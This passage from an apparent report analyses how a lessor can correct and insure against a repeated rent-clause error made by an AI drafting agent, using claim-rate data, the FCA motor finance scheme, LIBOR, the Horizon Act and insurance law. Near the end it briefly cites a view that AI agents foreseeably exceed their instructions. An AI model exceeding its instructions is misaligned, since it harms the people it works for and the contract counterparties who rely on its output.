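A lawyer should write the amendment once, and staff should fill in only the lease number, dates and amounts. If the drafting agent composes 1,200 new amendments, it may introduce new errors into some of them.

### Refunds with and without claim forms

A claim form saves a company money because most people never return it. The FTC collected data on 149 consumer class actions from seven of the largest US settlement administrators. In the cases that required a claim, the median share of notified people who filed one was 9%. Weighted by the number of people notified, the average was only 4%. The method of notice mattered:

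- Mailed packets with a claim form had an average claims rate of about 10%.
- Postcards had a rate of about 6%, or closer to 10% if they included a detachable form.
- Emails had a rate of about 3%.

Larger payments did not lead to significantly more claims, although people were more likely to cash larger cheques. The data are old and come mostly from each administrator's biggest cases between 2013 and 2015. An earlier study by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found a similar median claims rate of 8%, and JD Supra reports that claims rates in that study fell by nearly 90% when people had to supply documents. The FTC found that requiring documents had no significant effect, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

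In securities class actions from 2015 to 2024, approved claims covered about 44% of estimated damages in the median case, according to Yavorsky, Gemayel and Nguyen in *Approved Claims Rates in Securities Class Actions*. This newer figure is a share of money rather than people, and large investment funds have more reason to file than a consumer owed $69. Most class settlements still require claim forms, according to a survey of in-house lawyers at large companies by the law firm Carlton Fields (2026).

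When the FTC has a reliable customer list, it usually sends cheques without asking for a claim, and about 67% of recipients cash them. When it has to ask for claims, usually 5% to 20% of eligible people file one. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, argues from the FTC's data that settlements should avoid claim forms wherever possible.

| Method | Share who claim or cash | Lessees out of 1,200 | Refunds after 12 months |
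|---|---|---|---|
| Email with a claim form | 3% | 36 | $19,832 |
| Claim form, median settlement | 9% | 108 | $59,495 |
| Cheque without a form | 67% | 804 | $442,908 |
| Credit on the next rent bill | 100% | 1,200 | $661,056 |

The lessor has the bills and payment records, so a claim form would only make lessees repeat information it already holds. It can credit everyone's account at month 12, but at month 36 there are no more bills to credit. If it sent cheques and 67% of the lessees cashed them, about $2.17 million would remain unpaid. Refunding the bank accounts that paid the rent should reach more people. The lessor generally cannot keep the rest, because state unclaimed-property laws require companies to hand over uncashed refunds after a few years. Under most FTC orders, leftover money goes to the US Treasury, as the FTC explains in its 2024 refund report.

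### Disputes, outside checks and records

Some lessees will dispute the amount, for example because they may want late fees back or may have negotiated a flat rent. An internal review is cheapest, but the lessor would be judging its own mistake. If one lessee in 20 asked for an independent review, at an assumed $500 each, the lessor would pay $30,000. Mass arbitration could cost the lessor about $2,831 per lease.

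An outside accountant should check the refunds before the lessor pays them. The check delays payment but adds only a little interest, provided the lessor has already stopped sending the wrong bills. Recalculating a random sample of 300 refunds, at 15 minutes each and $200 an hour, would cost $15,000. If the accountant found no errors in the sample, the error rate across all the refunds would probably be below 1%.

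For each lease, the lessor should add the notice, the amendment, the calculation and proof of payment to the records from its investigation. It should also record why it left any flagged lease unchanged. With these files, the lessor can show an auditor, a court or a buyer of the leases that a particular lessee has no remaining claim. It should keep them at least until the last limitation period ends.

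### The UK motor finance scheme

The FCA's scheme is much larger, and it had to compensate people without knowing exactly what each had lost. Car dealers arranged loans for their customers and took commission from the lenders. Under some arrangements, a dealer could earn more by raising the customer's interest rate. In 2025 the UK Supreme Court found that one such loan, to Marcus Johnson, was unfair, partly because of its large, undisclosed commission.

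Section 404 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 allows the FCA to order firms to compensate customers for a widespread failure. Its final rules, published on 30 March 2026, cover 12.1 million loans taken out between 2007 and 2024, with average compensation of £829.

In most cases the customer receives the average of the commission and the estimated extra interest they paid on the loan, plus interest on the refund. The estimate assumes that a fair loan rate would have been 17% lower for loans from April 2014 and 21% lower for older ones, so the fair rate for a 10% loan from 2018 would be 8.3%. If the commission was £1,000 and the estimated loss £600, the customer would receive £800 plus interest. The FCA caps the payment in about a third of these cases, so that customers do not end up better off than if the lender had treated them fairly. The interest on the refund is one percentage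 point above the Bank of England's base rate, with a minimum of 3%.

Customers who have not complained must opt in within six months of hearing from their lender. The FCA expects 75% of eligible customers to take part, which would reduce total compensation from £10 billion to £7.5 billion. The expected rate is far above the claims rates in US class actions. Heavy publicity may increase participation. The size of the payments may too, although the FTC's data give little support for this.

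Running the scheme should cost firms another £1.6 billion, or about 21p for every £1 of compensation. The FCA estimates that handling complaints without a scheme would cost lenders £6.3 billion more. Consumers can ask the Financial Ombudsman Service to review whether a lender followed the rules. Senior managers must take formal responsibility for delivering the scheme.

Both sides have challenged the FCA's car finance redress scheme. Three lenders have gone to the Upper Tribunal, and *FCA 'worked backwards' to justify car finance redress, say lenders* (Norman, 2026) reports their criticism of the FCA's reasoning. Consumer Voice, a consumer group, says the scheme underpays drivers to protect lenders, according to International Adviser's *FCA boss accused of threatening consumer group over £9.1bn car loan scheme*.

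In July 2026 the tribunal suspended lenders' duty to calculate and pay compensation. FCA's *Motor finance scheme partially suspended* explains that lenders must still identify the affected loans, gather data and tell some complainants that they are owed nothing. The tribunal will hear the case from 16 February to 3 March 2027 (Wraight, 2026, *Tribunal extends motor finance challenge hearing to 3 March with redress suspended*). If the tribunal upholds the scheme and nobody appeals, the FCA expects payments to begin in 2027. If the scheme fails, the FCA may tell lenders to resolve complaints one by one, because a revised scheme could delay compensation until 2028 or later.

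### One signature or one statute

Two other bulk repairs dealt with the end of LIBOR, an interest rate benchmark that banks had written into contracts worldwide. At the end of 2020, contracts worth about $223 trillion used its US dollar version, and many had no workable replacement rate.

The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the derivatives industry's trade body, published an amendment called a protocol in October 2020. By signing it once, a firm changed its existing derivatives contracts with every other firm that signed, without negotiating with each one separately. About 12,000 firms had signed when the protocol took effect on 25 January 2021. ISDA could not compel firms to sign, so a contract stayed unchanged if either party refused.

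Getting consent was impractical for many bonds, because changing the interest rate can require every investor to agree. Congress therefore passed the Adjustable Interest Rate (LIBOR) Act in March 2022. When dollar LIBOR ended in mid-2023, the Act substituted a rate chosen by the Federal Reserve, but only in contracts under US law that had no workable replacement. It also added a fixed margin, 0.26161 percentage points for three-month LIBOR, to keep the new rate close to the old one. The Act protects parties from lawsuits over the change.

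The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024 went further by overriding court decisions. Horizon, the accounting software in British post offices, reported shortfalls that did not exist. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases connected to it, and by January 2024 appeals had overturned only 93 of those convictions. The Act quashed the remaining eligible convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland on 24 May 2024, and Scotland passed its own law. Nobody had to apply. Eligibility depended on facts such as the offence, the date and whether the branch used Horizon. The government accepted that the Act might clear some guilty people, so it required anyone who sought compensation, which is paid through a separate scheme, to sign a statement of innocence.

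| Method | Scale | Authority | Position in December 2026 | What a company can copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCA scheme | 12.1 million loans | A regulator's statutory power | Compulsory payments suspended until the legal challenge ends | A published formula, deadlines and outside review |
| ISDA protocol | About 12,000 firms at the start | Each firm's consent | LIBOR has ended, so its main work is done | One amendment that every customer can accept online |
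| LIBOR Act | US contracts without a workable replacement | An Act of Congress | The switch took place in 2023 | Automatic correction, if it favours the customer |
| Horizon Act | Hundreds of convictions | An Act of Parliament | Convictions quashed in May 2024 | Objective criteria and no application |

The lessor has less power than a legislature, but its task is easier than ISDA's because it is a party to every lease and can lower the rent on its own. It can also err, as the Horizon Act does, toward including too many people rather than too few. Of the 1,200 lessees, 120 have no record of the agreed rent and would struggle to win a reformation claim. Refunding them after 12 months costs $66,106, and arguing with each of them could easily cost more.

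### Missed, wrongly flagged and undercharged leases

The 60 leases that the search missed need a remedy that does not depend on finding them. The lessor could publicly promise that no lessee will pay more than one 3% increase a year unless the deal record shows that they agreed to more. Applying that cap across its billing system would correct future bills on all 60 leases. Any account that the cap changes is probably one of the missing leases, so the lessor can refund the lessee. The overcharge on the 60 leases totals $33,053 after 12 months and $329,117 after 36 months. By 36 months, there are no future bills that could reveal the missing leases, so the lessor would have to search old payment records and keep the refund offer open.

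The search also wrongly flagged 127 leases. If the lessor paid a standard refund on every flagged lease, these lessees would receive $69,962 after 12 months or $696,632 after 36. Reading all 1,267 flagged leases at ten minutes each and $60 an hour would cost about $12,670. Calculating refunds from actual payments gives zero for anyone who paid the right rent, so it catches most of these mistakes before the reading is complete. People still need to read the leases before the letters go out, because a letter announcing an overcharge that never happened would confuse the lessee.

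The 300 leases with no increase need separate treatment because correcting them would raise the rent. The lessor has lost nothing on them after 12 months, since the first increase was not due until month 13. The lessor could send the 180 lessees who signed identical term sheets a copy of their sheet and ask them to agree to the increase from a future date. That would protect up to $196,344. Waiving the increase for the other 120 would cost $130,896.

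Waiving the shortfall for all 300 would cost $327,240, but the lessor would avoid asking some customers for more money while apologising to others for overcharging them. Waiving it is probably the better choice once the leases have ended. The lessor should not try to recover the shortfall by reducing the refunds, because the overcharged lessees do not owe that money.

### How a repair can fail

A repair can contain its own bulk error. On 26 November 2026 the FCA admitted that it had put a small group of loans in the wrong category when it calculated the 17% adjustment. Early work suggested that the correct figure was within one percentage point of 17% and that the average effect was under £10 per agreement (Wraight, *FCA admits motor finance categorisation errors*, 2026). An error of £10 on all 12.1 million loans would total £121 million. The FCA found the mistake while preparing its response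 to the legal challenges (Business Quarter, *FCA identifies motor finance calculation errors*, 2026). The tribunal had already ordered it to disclose more detail of its calculations (Law360, *FCA Motor Finance Scheme Dispute Delayed To February 2027*).

A similar error in the leases could be hard to spot. Suppose the refund spreadsheet compares every bill with the starting rent of $1,000 and ignores the annual increase. The first-year refunds would be right, because the agreed rent that year is $1,000. But over three years, the lessor would overpay $1,090.80 on each lease, or $1,308,960 in total. The accountant's sample should therefore include payments from every year of the lease.

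Settlements can make such errors permanent. Barclays had been offering some car loan customers early payment if they gave up further claims, and the FCA asked it to pause after finding the mistake. Customers who had accepted can keep the money if the final figure is lower but cannot ask for more if it is higher. A lessor can avoid this by promising to pay the difference if it later finds that a refund was too small.

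A release, in which the lessee gives up further claims, also needs fair notice. In an FCA survey of 590 car loan customers who had complained or were considering it, 89% wanted a settlement offer immediately. *FCA backs early car finance offers that match scheme, with acceptance final* (Wraight, 2026) describes the FCA's conditions for such offers, which would suit a lessor too. Customers should get at least a month to respond and an offer no lower than the scheme's maximum. Lenders must explain what accepting means and must not imply that the FCA has approved the offer.

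But asking for a release turns an automatic refund into something like a claims process, since the lessee has to sign and return the release. The lessor should pay the undisputed amount without conditions and ask for a release only when it pays extra to settle a dispute.

If a class action is pending but not yet certified, a US company can usually contact the proposed class members and settle with them directly. However, a judge can restrict misleading communications under Rule 23(d), and courts have cancelled releases when a company did not mention the lawsuit. In *Kleiner v. First National Bank of Atlanta* (1985), a bank secretly telephoned borrowers and persuaded about 2,800 of them to leave a class action. The Eleventh Circuit upheld penalties against the bank's lawyers. A lessor with a pending case should describe the lawsuit in its letter, give the contact details of the lessees' lawyers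 and show the draft to the judge.

In *Campbell-Ewald Co. v. Gomez* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an unaccepted offer of full payment does not end a plaintiff's claim. But an existing refund programme can weaken the case for a class action. In 2011 the Seventh Circuit refused to let buyers of recalled toy beads sue as a class for refunds that the recall already offered, because the lawsuit would have added legal fees and given them little more. A lessor that credits every account, with interest, before anyone sues would have a similar argument, but one that requires claim forms and pays 9% of its lessees would not.

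## Allocating the loss before an error occurs

A lessor can settle who will pay if its drafting agent repeats an error before it signs any leases. It can negotiate with the vendor, put correction rules in its leases and buy insurance. Legislatures can also set a rule for everyone. These tools all work less well for repeated errors than for scattered ones, because the losses arrive together.

### The arithmetic of correlated loss

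Suppose each of the 12,000 leases independently has a 10% chance of containing the quarterly clause. The lessor should expect 1,200 faulty leases, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of √(12,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 33. The lessor can be almost certain that the number will be between 1,100 and 1,300, and can budget for that many.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that a bad template makes all 12,000 leases wrong and a 90% chance that none are. The average number of wrong leases is still 1,200, but the standard deviation is 12,000 × √(0.1 × 0.9) = 3,600. If the template is bad, the three-year overcharge is $65,823,480, and a reserve equal to the lessor's average loss would cover only a tenth of it.

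Most error patterns fall between these extremes. If ρ is the correlation between errors in any two leases, the standard deviation of the number of faulty leases among *n* leases with error rate *p* is √(*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]).

| Correlation between leases | Standard deviation in leases | Standard deviation in overcharges |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 | $0.2 million |
| 0.01 | 361 | $2.0 million |
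| 0.1 | 1,139 | $6.2 million |
| 1 | 3,600 | $19.7 million |

Even a correlation of 0.01 makes the outcome eleven times as variable. The lessor cannot measure this correlation from one batch of leases, which provides only one overall error rate.

### Caps and indemnities in vendor contracts

Software vendors commonly limit their liability to the fees the customer paid over the previous year. If the lessor pays $120,000 a year for its drafting agent, that cap equals 1.8% of the $6,582,348 overcharge. Many contracts also exclude lost profits and other indirect losses, so the vendor may argue that it owes even less.

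It is fairer to compare the cap with the lessor's own costs, which exclude the refunds. Reading the flagged leases, checking the refunds and paying for independent reviews would cost about $57,670. Waiving the missing increases would add $327,240. The cap would cover 31% of that total. If all 1,200 lessees went to arbitration instead, the cap would cover less than 4% of the lessor's $3,397,500 bill.

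Few drafters seem to have dealt with this problem. Bloomberg Law's *AI’s Risks Fly Under Contract Drafters’ Radar* (2026) searched more than 670 publicly filed technology service and development agreements signed since the start of 2023 and found that AI-specific terms rarely appear. Companies generally file only their more important contracts, so an ordinary software subscription may well be no more likely to include such terms.

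An indemnity, a promise to cover claims by outsiders, can be worth more than a higher cap, depending on which claims it covers. An indemnity against copyright claims, for example, would not protect a lessor against customers' complaints about their rent. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's IPO prospectus discloses uncapped indemnities. But Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, describe AI developers' indemnities as narrow, because developers will not accept open-ended liability for everything their customers build.

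Removing the cap may not help either. A vendor with 500 customers paying $120,000 a year each has $60 million in annual revenue. If one bad update caused every customer the same $6.58 million loss, the vendor would owe $3.29 billion and could not pay. If such an error had a 1% chance of happening each year, the vendor would also have to add about $65,800 to each customer's annual fee just to cover the average loss.

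A lessor could more realistically ask for a separate cap of, say, $1 million for repeated errors, with proof of matching insurance. It should also ask the vendor to promise to report known defects within days, give notice before replacing the model, and keep old versions and logs, which would cost the vendor little. Early warning is worth far more than the standard cap, because refunds grow from $108,000 after six months to $6,582,348 after 36.

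### The European Law Institute's draft terms

The lessor can also agree with its lessees on what happens when the agent writes something unexpected. The European Law Institute, an association of lawyers and academics, is preparing model terms for this with UNCITRAL. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft dated 28 May, which the institute has not yet approved. The terms cover only contracts between businesses. They suit a framework agreement, such as a master lease, that governs many later deals.

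The draft starts from the rule in Article 7 of the Model Law, that a system's output binds the party who uses it, and lets the parties make an exception for unexpected outcomes. It offers three definitions:

- Under Option A, an outcome is unexpected if it falls outside the parameters or purposes in the contract. A quarterly clause would qualify if the master lease allows only annual increases.
- Option B asks what the parties could reasonably expect from that kind of system. A lessee could reply that everyone expects a language model to make occasional mistakes.
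- Under Option C, an outcome is unexpected if it departs from the settings or objectives that the user gave the system in accordance with the contract. This would cover an agent that ignored "3% a year", but probably not one that received "3%" with no interval.

The parties then choose how the user can escape such an outcome. These options also run from A to D, but the parties choose them separately from the definition.

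| Attribution option | What the lessor must do to escape the term | Result if it gives no notice |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | The term does not bind it |
| B | Object promptly and persuade the lessee to agree | The term binds it |
| C | Promptly reject the term, or promptly accept it | Unclear |
| D | Promptly reject the term | The term binds it |

Option D gives the lessee the most certainty, but the draft does not specify whether "promptly" runs from signature or from discovery. The lessor may not notice a missing increase until month 13, so the parties should choose discovery and add a final deadline.

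All four options protect the party whose system made the mistake, so, like Article 8 of the Model Law, they give an overcharged lessee no remedy. Option C lets the lessor accept the 1,200 quarterly clauses that favour it and reject the 300 omissions that do not. A party that escapes an outcome is also left with a gap in the lease, because the draft does not supply the term the parties meant to include.

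A separate rule in the draft lets the parties list approved systems in an annex and require a party that uses any other system to compensate the other side for its losses. If the annex names a model version and the vendor replaces it, the lessor could become liable without having changed anything. An annex that describes what the system must be able to do would avoid this.

### A clause for correcting repeated errors

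A lessor that wants to protect both sides could put the following clause in every lease:

1. The lessor will attach a one-page summary, taken directly from its deal records, that lists each monthly rent and the date it begins. Both parties will sign it.
2. If the lease and the summary differ on the rent, the summary applies from the start of the lease, subject to paragraph 5.
3. If the lessor learns that an automated system has made the same mistake in other leases, it will search all of them and notify every affected lessee within 30 days.
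4. The lessor will refund any overpayment, with interest at 3% a year, within 60 days of learning of the mistake. The lessee need not file a claim.
5. If the mistake made the rent too low, the lessor may charge the correct rent from the first bill due at least 30 days after it notifies the lessee. It may not recover the earlier shortfall.
6. Anyone who buys the lease takes it subject to this clause, even if the lessee has promised elsewhere to pay a buyer in full.

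The second paragraph matters most because with it a court only has to apply the lease as written. A lessee would otherwise normally need reformation. The 120 lessees who have no record of the agreed rent would each have a signed one.

In return, the lessor would lose $108,000 of past rent on the 300 leases if it noticed the missing increases only after 24 months. Identical summaries would also make a class action easier to certify, although lessees who receive automatic refunds have little reason to bring one. A bank may pay less for leases whose rents can still change.

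The clause fails if the deal record is wrong, because the summary then repeats the mistake. It also fails if the drafting agent can rewrite or omit it.

### How insurers count claims

Errors and omissions insurance, which covers financial loss from mistakes in a company's work, is the closest fit for a faulty lease. The payout depends heavily on whether 1,200 complaints count as 1,200 claims or one. An aggregation clause treats several claims as one if a link defined in the policy connects them, and it can favour either the insurer or the policyholder, as Mondaq's *Counting Claims After Lloyds TSB* explains.

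With a deductible of $10,000 per claim, the insurer pays nothing on 1,200 separate claims of $5,485.29. If they count as one claim, it pays $6,572,348 or the policy limit, whichever is less. The table adds a limit of $5 million per claim and assumes no annual limit.

| Claims against the lessor | Payout if they count separately | Payout if they count as one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 overcharges of $5,485.29 | $0 | $5,000,000 |
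| 1,200 arbitrations costing about $2,831 each | $0 | $3,387,500 |
| 400 forklift injuries averaging $75,000 | $26,000,000 | $5,000,000 |

The insurer may refuse to pay for the overcharges however it counts them. In *Level 3 Communications v. Federal Insurance* (2001), the Seventh Circuit held that returning wrongly obtained money is not an insurable loss. Many policies also exclude refunds. The arbitration costs are a safer example, if the policy covers legal costs and applies the deductible to them.

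The leading English case is *Lloyds TSB v Lloyds Bank Group Insurance* (2003). Companies in the banking group had sold private pensions to people who already had workplace schemes, often without the advice the regulator's rules required. CMS's *House of Lords overturn Court of Appeal decision on aggregation* reports that the resulting claims totalled about £125 million and that none exceeded £35,000. The deductible was £1 million per claim, so the insurer owed nothing unless the claims could be combined.

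The policy combined claims that resulted from "any single act or omission (or related series of acts or omissions)". The trial judge found a single omission, the management's failure to train its sales staff. The Court of Appeal disagreed but found a related series, because the sales had a common origin. The House of Lords unanimously ruled for the insurer. It held that each customer's claim resulted from a separate breach of the rules in a separate sale, and that poor training did not make those thousands of breaches a single act or omission. Lord Hoffmann added that acts form a related series only if together they caused each of the claims.

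Under that wording, the outcome could depend on how the drafting error was made. If an employee typed "quarter" into a template, one act produced every faulty lease, and the lessor could argue for a single claim. If the agent made the mistake separately in 1,200 drafts, the insurer would compare each draft to a pension sale, and the weak instruction behind the drafts to the poor training. The lessor would need to show from its logs that one change in the system caused all 1,200 errors.

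Other policies combine claims that arise from one "event" or one "originating cause". The "cause" wording combines more claims, according to Clyde & Co's *Aggregation of Losses* (2002). In *Caudle v Sharp* (1995), an underwriter signed 32 loss-making reinsurance contracts without properly researching asbestos claims, and the Court of Appeal held that this ignorance was not an event. A model's tendency to write "quarter" for "year" is similar, because it does not happen at a particular time and place. It could still be an originating cause, since a cause can be a continuing state of affairs.

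English solicitors' insurance policies can treat claims arising from similar acts in "a series of related matters or transactions" as one claim. In *AIG Europe v Woodman* (2017), the UK Supreme Court required a real connection between the transactions themselves. It found that connection between the transactions of investors in the same holiday development, but not between those of investors in two different developments. Equipment leases with 1,200 unrelated lessees would probably fail that test, even if they contained identical errors.

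A lessor that mainly fears small overcharges should ask for policy wording that treats all claims from the same fault in an automated system's instructions, data, model or output as one. That wording would hurt a lessor whose main risk is serious injuries, because all the injury claims would share one limit. An annual deductible, after which the insurer pays every claim in full, would protect the lessor whether a court counts the claims as one or many.

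### AI exclusions and AI policies

Older liability policies usually do not mention AI, so insurers may have been covering AI losses without charging for them. Lyons compares this to the early years of hacking losses, after which insurers excluded cyber risks from ordinary policies and sold separate cover (*Arising Out of AI?*, 2026). Lyons expects a new round of disputes over how far AI exclusions reach.

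The best-known exclusions come from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard forms for US insurers. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to add ISO's form CG 40 47 to a general liability policy. The form removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines to include any trained system that can produce text. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes two related forms and quotes an insurance lawyer who sees more insurers filing to use all three.

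The ISO forms matter little for the rent error, because general liability insurance covers injury, property damage and harms such as defamation. They matter more if the agent leaves out a duty to inspect a forklift's brakes and a worker is hurt. The insurer would argue that the injury arose out of generative AI, and the lessor would reply that it arose from worn brakes.

The insurer W. R. Berkley's exclusion is a bigger threat to a lessor. Leung and colleagues report that it applies to errors and omissions policies and to directors' and officers' policies, which cover shareholder suits. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that Berkley's proposed wording would exclude any claim resulting from any use of AI, and that AIG and Great American have also asked regulators to approve exclusions.

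By November 2026, AI exclusions were spreading through both general liability and errors and omissions policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). The chief executive of the broker Marsh warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that policies that don't mention AI could also leave claims in dispute. Before renewing its policy, a lessor should get its insurer's written position on AI-drafted contracts.

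It can also buy cover specifically for AI. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI risks with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Where insurers took a visible position on a risk, 53% of those positions were to cover it, 27% were unclear and 20% were to exclude it. The figures come mainly from public materials such as product pages rather than signed policies, so they probably overstate the cover. Two examples show what is on offer:

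- Armilla, a specialist AI insurer, sells liability cover with limits of up to $25 million.
- Munich Re backs performance guarantees that AI companies give their customers. A drafting vendor could, for instance, promise that fewer than one rent clause in 1,000 will be wrong and insure that promise.

No product in the comparison covers a failure that strikes many insured companies at once. Insurance works because losses are mostly independent, so everyone's premiums can cover the few customers who have claims. If an insurer has 1,000 customers who each have a 1% chance of losing $6.58 million, it expects ten claims. If the losses are independent, $150 million would almost always cover them. But if all 1,000 customers use the same model and it fails for everyone, the losses total $6.58 billion. The Decoder reports that Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry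 could absorb a single $400 million loss, but not 1,000 or 10,000 claims from one AI provider's error.

Leung and colleagues assess several ways to share that risk. Companies in one industry could form a mutual insurer, reinsurers could pool their exposure, or the government could pay losses above a threshold, as the United States does for terrorism. Investors could also take on the risk through catastrophe bonds, but those need a clear trigger, such as a hurricane's wind speed. There is no agreed equivalent for a model update that damages contracts.

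Using a second supplier is simpler. Suppose each agent has an independent 10% chance of getting all its leases wrong. If two agents write 6,000 leases each, instead of one agent writing all 12,000, the chance that all 12,000 are wrong falls from 10% to 1%, but the chance that at least half are wrong rises from 10% to 19%. However, models share errors. With the 0.56 correlation that Hossain and colleagues found between AI judges, the chance that both agents fail would be about 6%, which is still lower than the 10% chance with one agent.

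### Making developers liable

Legislation could move the loss to the developer, which is better placed than any lessee to fix a fault in its model. One correction protects every business that uses the model, and lessees could more easily sue as a class. The main objection is that a developer knows nothing about individual deals, such as whether a lessor wanted annual or quarterly increases. The fault may also lie in the lessor's own data.

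Lawmakers made several proposals in autumn 2026, but most would not reach a wrong rent clause:

- Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, describes Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. It was still draft legislation in October, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Of these proposals it comes closest to helping lessees, if its final text includes purely financial loss.
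- A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents only (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).
- New Jersey's A5607 would make chatbot providers liable for injuries to users even if they took all reasonable care. Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, reports that it was in committee in November. The lessor, not the lessee, uses the drafting agent, which may not count as a chatbot at all.
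- Senate negotiators were working on a duty of care for AI companies in September. Their draft would also override state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), so it could remove some protections while adding others.

In the EU, the new Product Liability Directive does not cover purely financial loss, and lawmakers disagree over whether to revive separate AI liability rules. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a Green member of the European Parliament compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, a comparison that suits physical damage better than a faulty contract.

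Courts could also extend liability themselves. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence law should cover economic injury when a model behaves much as a person would in committing a serious wrong. A model that deceived lessees might meet that test, but one that confused "quarter" with "year" probably would not.

Strict liability, which does not depend on fault, would bring back the insurance problem. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) warn that it would discourage deployers from using AI agents if they cannot manage or insure the risk. Developers face a similar limit. According to Sellers, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a catastrophic incident could exceed the available insurance. Blycha and colleagues still reject unpredictability as an excuse, arguing that after so many published incidents, deployers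 can foresee that agents will exceed their instructions, even if nobody can predict the exact mistake.

### Liability for using a defective tool

A legislature could instead penalise a business for using a defective or untested drafting agent, regardless of what any particular lease contains. Nobody would have to prove what each lessee had agreed to, and the penalty could apply before anyone lost money.

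Under such a rule, though, most of the money would go to the wrong people. With a fixed award of $500 per lease, the lessor would owe $6 million on its 12,000 leases, which is close to the actual overcharge, but $5.25 million of that would go to lessees whose leases are correct. The 1,200 overcharged lessees would share $600,000, about 9% of what they lost. In federal court, the lessees with correct leases might also lack standing.

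A presumption would be more precise. Once lessees proved that an agent had repeated an error, the lessor would have to show that each affected lease matched the deal. That would help the 120 lessees with no records, whose overcharges total $658,235, and give lessors a reason to keep good records.

### Barring the autonomy defence

California has taken a smaller step with AB 316, which bars defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy for harm (California Legislature, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). The law firm Baker Botts reports that the ban took effect on 1 January 2026 and calls it "narrow but targeted". Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, called it a "simple but powerful guardrail" in her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

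The law firm's description fits the lease example better. The section removes one defence without creating a new claim. A vendor can still argue that it could not have foreseen the error, that something else caused the loss, or that the lessor's vague instruction was partly to blame. The economic loss rule still applies. The section changes little for the lessor, because contract law already treats the agent's output as the lessor's own.

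### Preventing the error

Preventing a repeated error costs much less than insuring against it or litigating it. The lessor can start by locking the clauses that should never vary. A lawyer writes the rent clause once, the database fills in the starting rent and the rate, and the agent cannot edit the rest. Before signature, a simple program compares the clause in each lease with the approved text, character by character, and blocks any lease that differs.

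Locking a clause means that any error in it is the same in every lease, instead of varying from one lease to the next. A misprint in the approved clause would appear in all 12,000 leases, which is the worst case for correlated loss. But such a misprint is easy to find, so two people should check the locked text before its first use and after every change.

The lessor can release leases in stages to catch errors in wording that the agent must still write. It might issue 100, have people read every one, and continue only if they find no serious error. A defect that affects 10% of leases would almost certainly appear in the first 100. One that affects 2.5%, like the missing increase, would have an 8% chance of not appearing, so a second stage of 1,000 is worthwhile. At ten minutes a lease and $60 an hour, reading both stages would cost $11,000. Each stage should include every type of customer,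 since some errors affect only one group.

A new model version or an edited instruction can introduce an error after the release is complete. If the lessor signs about 230 leases a week and reads a random 30 of them, it has a 96% chance of catching a new error that affects 10% of leases within the first week. By then, about 23 leases would be faulty instead of 1,200. The weekly reading costs $300, or $15,600 a year.

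Reading every lease before signature would cost $120,000, as much as the agent itself. That would cancel much of the saving from automation, but it comes to only $10 for a lease worth $37,090.80. Such a reading makes sense for terms that a program cannot check and that could cause serious harm, such as the duty to inspect forklift brakes.

The checks should not depend on the system that wrote the lease. For rent, the best check is ordinary software that calculates all 36 payments from the deal record and compares them with the payments the lease requires. If a second AI model has to read the clause first, the lessor can test that model by planting errors in copies of old leases. If the model catches all 59 planted errors, the lessor can be about 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of errors of that kind. The lessor should repeat the test whenever either model changes.
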